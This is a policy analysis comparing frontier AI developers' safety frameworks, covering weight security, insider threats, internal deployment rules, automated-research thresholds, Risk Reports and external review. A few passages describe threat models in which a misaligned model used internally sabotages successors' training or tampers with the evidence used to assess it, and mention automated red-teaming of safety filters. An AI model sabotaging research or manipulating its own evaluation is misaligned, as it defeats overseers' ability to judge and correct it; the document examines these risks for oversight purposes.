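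The argument about weapons is incomplete because more people could end up using a stolen model than could steal it. One employee could publish the weights, and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards. The cost of hardware would limit how many people could do this, and Anthropic may think such a leak very unlikely, but it doesn't address the case in its published reasoning.

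Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, which cover some of what the text of version 2.2 leaves out. For example, an employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. This obstructs the kind of insider that version 2.2 excludes.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large files, a low limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than eleven days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and did not yet claim this much protection. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the range it had predicted.

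The timing could mean that Anthropic narrowed a standard it would soon have to meet, or that it worked through the threats in detail only when it needed to. Either way, the revision loosened the written commitment, since it removed attackers from the standard and added nothing.

### What versions 3.0 to 3.4 still require

Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contains the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic instead promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections. It may replace specific measures with others that are at least as robust, and it will publish updates in its Risk Reports. The policy does not list attackers or give an expected share of staff for security work.

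The table compares the security provisions in version 2.2 with those in versions 3.0 to 3.4.

| Danger | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's plan, 3.0 to 3.4 | Recommendation for the industry, 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make weapons | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helping expert teams to develop new weapons | ASL-4 expected, but not yet specified | At least ASL-3 protections, for a wider range of uses | Roughly SL4 |
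| Automating entry-level AI research | ASL-3 | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research, and central records that AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, with strict controls on insiders |

GovAI concluded that Anthropic had kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments on future security. The later revisions, 3.1 to 3.4, changed some thresholds in the first column, but their changelogs list no change to the security measures.

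Anthropic's recommendation on insiders is far stricter than anything in its own standard. For models that can automate AI research, it says a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. A year earlier, it had excluded some of these insiders from ASL-3, which applies to less capable models.

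Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits. Version 2.2 called for audit plans, which Anthropic expected to include independent validation of its threat models, sample checks of whether its controls worked, and regular test attacks by well-known outside experts. Management would receive the findings. From version 3.0 on, only the more general statement in the Frontier Compliance Framework remains.

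Zhu found that Anthropic never connects the audit commitments with that document in its account of version 3.0. He also found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check how its wording has changed. The policy still provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its security works.

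By Zhu's strict measure, developers' accounts failed to identify 71% of changes to commitments on governance, security and mitigation, compared with 61% of changes to commitments on testing and evidence.

### Other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires security controls for every model at the High level. These include layered defences, restrictions on staff access, protection of the software supply chain and independent audits, but OpenAI does not set a RAND security level. The Beta version had already called for hardened security once a model reached high risk, so the 2025 version mainly made the requirement more specific. OpenAI isolated its research systems after an incident in 2026, but this changed its practice and not the framework's text.

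In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is close to SL3. In its own 2025 framework, Meta limited access to such models to a core research team and promised protection against hacking, but did not specify how capable the attackers might be.

xAI made its wording firmer that year. In February, it said it intended to adopt security that would stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its model, and in August it said it had done so. Zhu's rules count this as a firmer commitment, but without an audit, outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

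### When a higher level leaves out likely attackers

A developer can adopt a higher security level that still doesn't cover the attackers most likely to succeed. Security standards should therefore be compared by the attackers they cover, which the names of their levels may not show.

| Attacker | SL2 | SL2+ | ASL-3 in version 2.0 | ASL-3 in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised cybercrime | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
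| Employees without access to weight systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employees with access to weight systems | No | Yes, though the measures are optional | Yes, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | No |
| States that target the company | No | No | No | No |

A change tightens a security requirement if it adds attackers to those covered and removes none. The move from SL2 to SL2+ therefore qualifies, even though states remain out of scope. The May 2025 revision loosened ASL-3, which kept its name but covered fewer attackers. Activating ASL-3 still improved on the ASL-2 protections that Anthropic's models had until then, which aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers, but the improvement was smaller than it would have been under the October 2024 text.

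How much tighter commitments reduce risk is a separate question, and it is hardest to answer for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, yet it recommends a security level designed for non-state attackers. It reasons that automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the cost. This assumes that defenders would have time to adapt, but a state that stole a model secretly could use it before they knew they needed to.

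Anthropic left out states because it believed they would gain little from an ASL-3 model. That belief is relatively easy to test, because a developer can measure how much a model helps experts. It will no longer hold once models are good enough to help states, which is why version 2.2 provided for a higher level.

### Cost and what one company can achieve

Google DeepMind mentions "costs to innovation" when explaining most of its levels. It does not list them, but security measures generally slow researchers down by adding approvals and limiting which tools and data they can use. Anthropic had its Claude models help review routine code changes so that its new checks would not take too much of engineers' time. Automating AI research is the only case where Google DeepMind says the danger justifies security that substantially hinders innovation, and it insists that the whole field must share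 that burden.

A company acting alone may be unable to reach some security levels, whatever it spends. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's version 3.0, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and wrote that standards such as SL5 are not currently possible. This helps explain why Anthropic would not promise SL5. It explains less well why Anthropic dropped the minimum in version 2.2, which was protection against states and so closer to SL4.

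Anthropic relies mainly on an argument about competitors, and Google DeepMind makes a similar one. If one developer protects its weights against states and the others do not, a state can steal a comparable model from another developer. This argument is strong when several companies have models of similar ability, but weak when one company is well ahead, because a state then can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

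Anthropic has promised to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company is clearly ahead. The promise refers to the industry recommendations, which include security of roughly SL4. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies.

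## Extending rules to internal use and automated AI research

Security rules protect a model from theft, but they don't cover what the developer's own staff do with it or what it does on the company's systems. Developers use models for coding and research before releasing them, and some models are never released to the public. A framework that applies only at public release doesn't cover this internal use.

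### Why release is too late

In the near term, Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned models to be a concern mainly inside major AI companies. A model that staff use heavily could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Employees may also face fewer restrictions than customers, because internal tools often lack the filters on public products.

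Even without misuse or misalignment, models that do AI research can speed up development until tests and safeguards no longer keep pace. Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability in twelve months and needs nine months to prepare safeguards. If research then goes twice as fast, the ability arrives in six months and the safeguards are three months late, unless AI also speeds up the work on safeguards. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems might do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, so a deceptive model could tamper with the evidence used to assess it.

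The first frameworks partly covered unreleased models. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level. OpenAI's Beta framework barred further development of a model whose risk remained Critical. But Anthropic had no threshold for AI research until October 2024, and OpenAI treated research ability as one part of model autonomy.

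### How three developers cover internal use

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule on what must happen before internal use. Since version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), it has required a safety case review before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level for AI research. Version 3.1 also rules out high-risk internal deployment if the company doesn't find the risk acceptable.

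However, a model reaches the threshold for accelerating AI research only after the acceleration has happened, which would probably take wide use of the model. The review that should come before wide use could therefore come after it. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below each level, which reduce this problem if the company acts on them.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers significant AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also made AI self-improvement a separate category. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it sustains progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months.

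OpenAI's rules require only security controls for models that reach the High level in the self-improvement category. These controls make a model harder to steal but don't limit how OpenAI's researchers use it, and that use is the source of the danger from self-improvement. The rules limit internal use only for models that are High for cybersecurity or Critical in any category.

Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. An internal model is included if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

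Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that determination.

| Rule | Internal models it covers | When it applies | What the developer must do |
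|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Models at a Critical Capability Level | Before large-scale or high-risk internal use | Write a safety case and approve it |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Models at the High level | Once the model reaches the level | Apply security controls |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Models at the High level | Before large-scale internal use | Protect against misalignment |
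| OpenAI, any tracked risk | Models at the Critical level | During development | Apply safeguards, and halt development until it has specified them |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Models with significantly greater risks than earlier ones | After Anthropic determines this | Publish an analysis within 30 days |

Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the company makes its determination, rather than on the first day of use. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The company's August Risk Report has a section on a review before internal deployment, but the policy doesn't specify a test that a model must pass before it is used internally.

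Under version 2.2, Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if it was far enough from the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The newer rules let the public learn more about internal models but put fewer conditions on having them.

### A model used for four months and never released

Suppose a developer starts using a new model for AI research on 1 February. The model is much better at this work than earlier ones. The developer retires it on 31 May without releasing it.

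| Developer | Required in 2023 | Required now |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular testing; a pause if the model reached the next safety level without adequate safeguards; no threshold for AI research | An analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risk; coverage in a Risk Report if it is in use on the report's coverage date |
| OpenAI | A risk score for autonomy and three other dangers; no further development if the risk remained Critical | Security controls if High for self-improvement; protection against misalignment before large-scale use if High for cybersecurity; safeguards during development if Critical |
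| Google DeepMind | Nothing, because its first framework dates from May 2024 | A safety case and approval before large-scale or high-risk use if the model reaches a level for AI research |

If Anthropic were the developer and made its determination on 15 February, it would have to publish an analysis by 17 March, while staff were still using the model. If it never made that determination, the 30-day rule would not apply.

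With coverage dates of 15 January and 15 July, the Risk Reports might not fill the gap, because the model would not be in use on either date. Anthropic also promises to discuss internal deployment decisions made between reports, which seems meant for cases like this one. But this promise also covers only models that Anthropic considers risky enough to be in scope.

Google DeepMind would have to act earlier than Anthropic, but its framework doesn't require it to publish the safety case. OpenAI's duties depend on which thresholds the model reaches, and its framework sets no deadline for telling the public about a model that OpenAI never releases. Laws in California and the European Union also require some reporting to authorities.

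Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used "heavily" alongside the released Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A framework that applied only at release would not have required Anthropic to mention its strongest model for this kind of work.

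### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic had been approaching its threshold for automated AI research, and in autumn 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, probably because of automation. In August, the company judged that the acceleration was still below a factor of two.

METR, which had access to the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR supported Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking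 they had not.

METR also carried out a broader assessment of Anthropic's research in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate alone could not establish whether the threshold in Anthropic's policy had been crossed, because the range runs from clearly below it to clearly above it and METR used a different baseline from the policy's.

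Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, announced its own conclusion in filings for investors. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

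These statements are compatible because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Relying on expectations is more cautious because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

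On 12 November, Zinner reported finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A week later, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Swedish news article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026).

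### What the threshold obliged Anthropic to do

The activated part is most likely Anthropic's list of plans for automated research, since the policy ties that list to this threshold. The company's other obligations depend on further conditions.

| Provision | What it requires | Whether the November determination triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | Ambitious security research, central records that AI searches for threats, alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards, and reports on all of these | Yes, though these are mostly public goals |
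| Analysis of an internal model | Publication within 30 days | Only if Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
| Compulsory external review | A full review of a significantly redacted Risk Report | Only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold |
| Commitment when in the lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if needed | Only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
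| Industry recommendations | Security of roughly SL4, and strict controls on insiders | No, since Anthropic has not committed to them on its own |

Anthropic completed its goal for internal testing of safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system to find ways around its filters and compared the system with bug bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September for its biological weapons classifiers.

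Anthropic can have met the threshold without having a model that triggers compulsory external review. That review depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular model crosses the threshold, but the company based its November determination on future models and the overall trend. Its plans at the threshold do include external review of its Risk Reports, so it may commission a review anyway. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

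None of these provisions automatically stops development, and version 2.2's minimum standard for security against theft by states no longer applies. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to delay development only if it leads its competitors or if all of them have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

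On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI that can build itself. According to Techkoll, the signatories include the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. They also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. His claim about private conversations is hard to verify. Anthropic did publicly tell investors that AI was already accelerating its research, but it also warned them that people might struggle to understand and control the process.

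The criticism would apply even if Anthropic had followed its policy exactly, because the policy lets it continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation with speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He shares some of the institute's concern but wants governments to impose the main limit on every developer. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

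### What an outsider can verify

The public can test a released model, but outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, how many people use it, or whether it runs experiments without supervision. The companies also decide for themselves when their rules apply. Anthropic judges whether risks are "significantly" greater, and Google DeepMind judges whether a deployment is large enough to need a review.

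Outside evaluators have seen more of developers' internal AI use than the public has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted. The pilot covered only one month, but it shows that competing companies can let the same outsider examine their internal use.

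Reviewers' access varies widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment using only the company's internal report. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they call the work "relatively lightweight" and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A review based only on a company's own report can find weak reasoning, but it can't show whether the company left out an important model or incident.

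METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible for evidence about how to speed up AI research, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on the question that decides whether the threshold applies.

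Anthropic has begun to publish some figures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Regular figures would make sudden changes easier to notice, but outsiders can't check them without access to the company's records. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could check whether a Risk Report omits a model that staff use every day, which readers can't tell from the published text.

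## Reports, reviewers and whistleblowing: procedural accountability

Embedded evaluators and Risk Reports are forms of procedural accountability, meaning rules about who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns about it. They do not add a safeguard to a model, and they reduce risk only if somebody acts on them, for example if a reviewer objects or a board refuses.

How much a procedure constrains a company depends on who does the checking and whether they can stop anything. The table ranks five forms of procedural accountability from weakest to strongest.

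| Form of check | What it can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Gives outsiders an argument they can dispute | Anthropic's Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Internal review | Finds errors before or after a decision | OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, Google DeepMind's governance body, Anthropic's noncompliance reporting |
| External review | Lets an outsider contradict the company in public | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
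| A reviewer the company cannot choose alone | Makes it harder to pick a friendly reviewer | Approval of reviewers by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| A body outside management that can block a decision | Stops the company from going ahead | Approval of some Risk Reports by Anthropic's board and the Trust |

The ranking is rough because more independent reviewers don't always have more power. METR, which is independent, cannot stop a release, whereas Google DeepMind's governance body can delay one even though it is part of the company.

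### From draft to published Risk Report

Before it introduced Risk Reports, Anthropic wrote reports on models' capabilities and safeguards under version 2.0 of its policy. It calls the May 2025 report a "proto-Risk Report". In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also give an overall judgement of risk and explain why it is carrying on.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the process:

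1. Anthropic's specialists assess each threat and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust.
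5. Anthropic publishes the report with some passages removed. It discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

For each threat, Anthropic must state how much risk remains after its safeguards, whether its models have crossed a threshold, and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models pose similar risk. Under these rules, Anthropic could report that a model's risk is high and still release it.

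The fourth step has one exception. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risks other developers already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. When the Trust appointed former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that the Trust's members are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company.

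This is the strongest procedural rule in the policy, but it may seldom apply. Management writes the argument, so executives who wanted to avoid the vote could base it mainly on other grounds. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

### When an outsider must review the report

Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it must get external review of any report on the model that is "significantly redacted". A report meets that description if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

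The policy has fairly demanding rules for reviewers. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see the whole report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

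The timing requirements are less demanding. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of that. If the chief executive approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 March, the reviewer would have it by 8 March and comments would be due by 7 April, more than a month after the chief executive's decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete external review before the board and the Trust see a report, and that it may require this later.

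Version 3.2, from April 2026, made external review harder for Anthropic's executives to control. The Trust can now require a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report. This power matters most because it doesn't depend on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed a threshold. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, but if it rejects Anthropic's choice, the policy doesn't let it appoint someone else. Anthropic also has to brief the Trust regularly.

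The Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, apparently because Anthropic wanted it to. A voluntary review protects the reviewer less. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's August review on misalignment, but the policy's rules for a formal review would not allow such a veto.

Version 3.4 made disclosure of redactions compulsory, but it also reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The smaller readership matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much. There are still many potential objectors,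 but Anthropic chooses who they are.

### What the first reviewers found

METR's most critical review concerned the part on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

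Part of the evidence was a survey about how the model was used inside Anthropic. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

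METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This was a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it depended on the model having been in use for about three months without trouble, which was evidence nobody had when Anthropic decided to release it.

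The reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. METR published two versions of its May review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, which METR expected to appear in the public report. The report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 had also been revised after review. METR (2026) first reviewed the 11 February version, then received a revised one on 3 March. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tried to mark every conclusion that rested on evidence the public could not see.

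By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI had accelerated its research. METR had pointed out the lack of such an estimate in May, but this may not have prompted the change, because the policy's threshold already covered acceleration as well as full automation.

It is harder to show that a review has changed a decision. METR accepted in both May and August that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, so these reviews did not test how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who thought the risk was too high. Anthropic's policy does not require the company to change its plans in that case.

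### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic went beyond its written policy. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

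Anthropic can still remove confidential information, and it removed a lot from METR's November assessment. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers have some idea of how much is missing, though they can't evaluate it themselves.

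Amodei describes embedded evaluation as a voluntary and unilateral commitment. Companies that signed a White House accord in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic's policy does not mention embedded evaluators, so the company could end their access without amending the policy.

How to pay evaluators is another unsolved problem. Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments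 use AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. METR, a nonprofit, doesn't have that particular conflict.

The August Risk Report also includes a more unusual check, a section in which Anthropic's Claude model reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. Claude may catch errors, but its review can't replace an outside one because Claude is the kind of system under assessment.

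### The Roadmap as a record of progress

The Frontier Safety Roadmap has no reviewer. Anthropic sets the goals and decides whether it has met them. The Roadmap is useful because Anthropic keeps the original wording of completed, changed and retired goals, so anyone can compare a result with what the company first set out to do.

Anthropic's goal for testing its filters did well in this comparison. The goal required its automated system to do at least as well as all the bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic tested this with eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, for 24 tests in total. The system beat the best human entry in 23 tests and equalled it in the other, and it took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they are specific enough for an evaluator with access to check.

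The result was less clear for a security project that Anthropic completed on 30 September. The goal was to explore what its main systems would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal, but admitted that it had not focused on the physical controls because it prioritized other work. A reader might call that a partial success. People outside the company can question its assessment only because they have the original text of the goal.

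Anthropic also reported that checking a representative sample of training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, had been less useful than it expected. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That may be a sensible way to save staff time. A binding commitment to run the check would have made it harder to stop, whether or not stopping was the right decision.

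### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees may notice problems that no reviewer thinks to ask about. GovAI points out that Anthropic's first policy already provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer to implement it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, expanded the officer's duties and added internal criticism and outside expert advice on assessments. It also removed the requirement that the board approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for this to be practical.

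Staff have been able to report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, but this works less well if the report is about the officer. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that it had introduced internally in February. It added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Under version 3.4, staff can report anonymously and can choose who receives the report. The options include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the report concerns the officer, a member of the board. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and may choose to tell the public.

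Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that bar people from criticising a company) in a way that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This could matter more to the public than the internal channels, since a former employee can speak when the company has chosen not to.

However, a process for reporting breaches covers only what the company has committed to do. In the same month that Anthropic improved its reporting process, it turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the industry, so the process no longer covers them. An employee who sees that the company falls short of SL4 security can raise the matter, but under the current policy the shortfall is not a breach.

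### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added Safeguards Reports to its framework in April 2025. In these reports, staff describe the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group uses the reports to advise OpenAI's leaders. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards, but not the reports themselves, so outsiders cannot check whether the published information omits a warning from a report. OpenAI's board can block a decision, but only if it chooses to step in.

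Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework makes internal review firmer by requiring the company's governance body to approve certain models before they can go ahead. But it gives no outsider a role like that of Anthropic's Trust, so the public has to rely on the company's assurance that the review is sound.

Meta's version 2 is the hardest to place because its 57 new commitments could fall anywhere on the scale. A promise to document a decision constrains Meta much less than a promise to let someone else overrule it. The new rule for high-risk models, for example, leaves Meta to validate its own safeguards. Giving an outside laboratory the power to reject those safeguards would have tightened the rule far more than requiring several extra documents.

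Internal review also depends on how a company organises its staff. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) wrote that responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity had passed to senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody seemed to have lost their job.

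OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added OpenAI's response the next day and acknowledged that her outlet should have sought comment before publishing.

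According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now lead separate areas of risk, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin was concerned that no single team now looked at all the risks together, which could matter for a model whose hacking skills make its autonomy more dangerous. OpenAI could answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group provide that overview. The framework's text did not change, so a reader who followed only the published versions would have missed the episode.

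### Can a document replace a limit?

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying it, partly because of the Risk Reports. They wrote that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Their case for procedure rests partly on incentives. Under the old policy, a company that admitted its model had crossed a high threshold faced very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave it a reason to hide the crossing. If the main consequence is a report, the company has less reason to hide it. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated research fits this argument, though the company was also about to sell shares and so had separate reasons to warn investors.

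Risk Reports have also exposed poor judgement. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its biological weapons filters on about 133 million conversations between contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote that he had been wrong and that Anthropic was revealing a lot it did not have to, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The filters were still off for these conversations when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, so writing a report does not guarantee that a company will fix a problem quickly.

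GovAI worries most that a report puts less pressure on a company than a limit does. If Anthropic had promised to pause and then released a dangerous model anyway, it would have faced intense public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. If it instead publishes a long report arguing that the risk is unacceptable but the release is justified, GovAI expects a weaker reaction, because Anthropic would have followed its policy. GovAI also objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, chooses its own redactions and must get independent review only in narrow circumstances.

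Karnofsky expected version 3.0 to upset some people. He pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, so the old commitments were less binding than they looked. That is true, but a company that has to rewrite a promise in public before breaking it faces criticism it would have avoided by promising nothing.

The contractor case suggests that procedures work best alongside firm requirements. Readers could see that something had gone wrong because Anthropic had said its filters should block help with biological weapons. If the policy had promised only to describe its safeguards, readers would have taken the same disclosure as a description of current practice.

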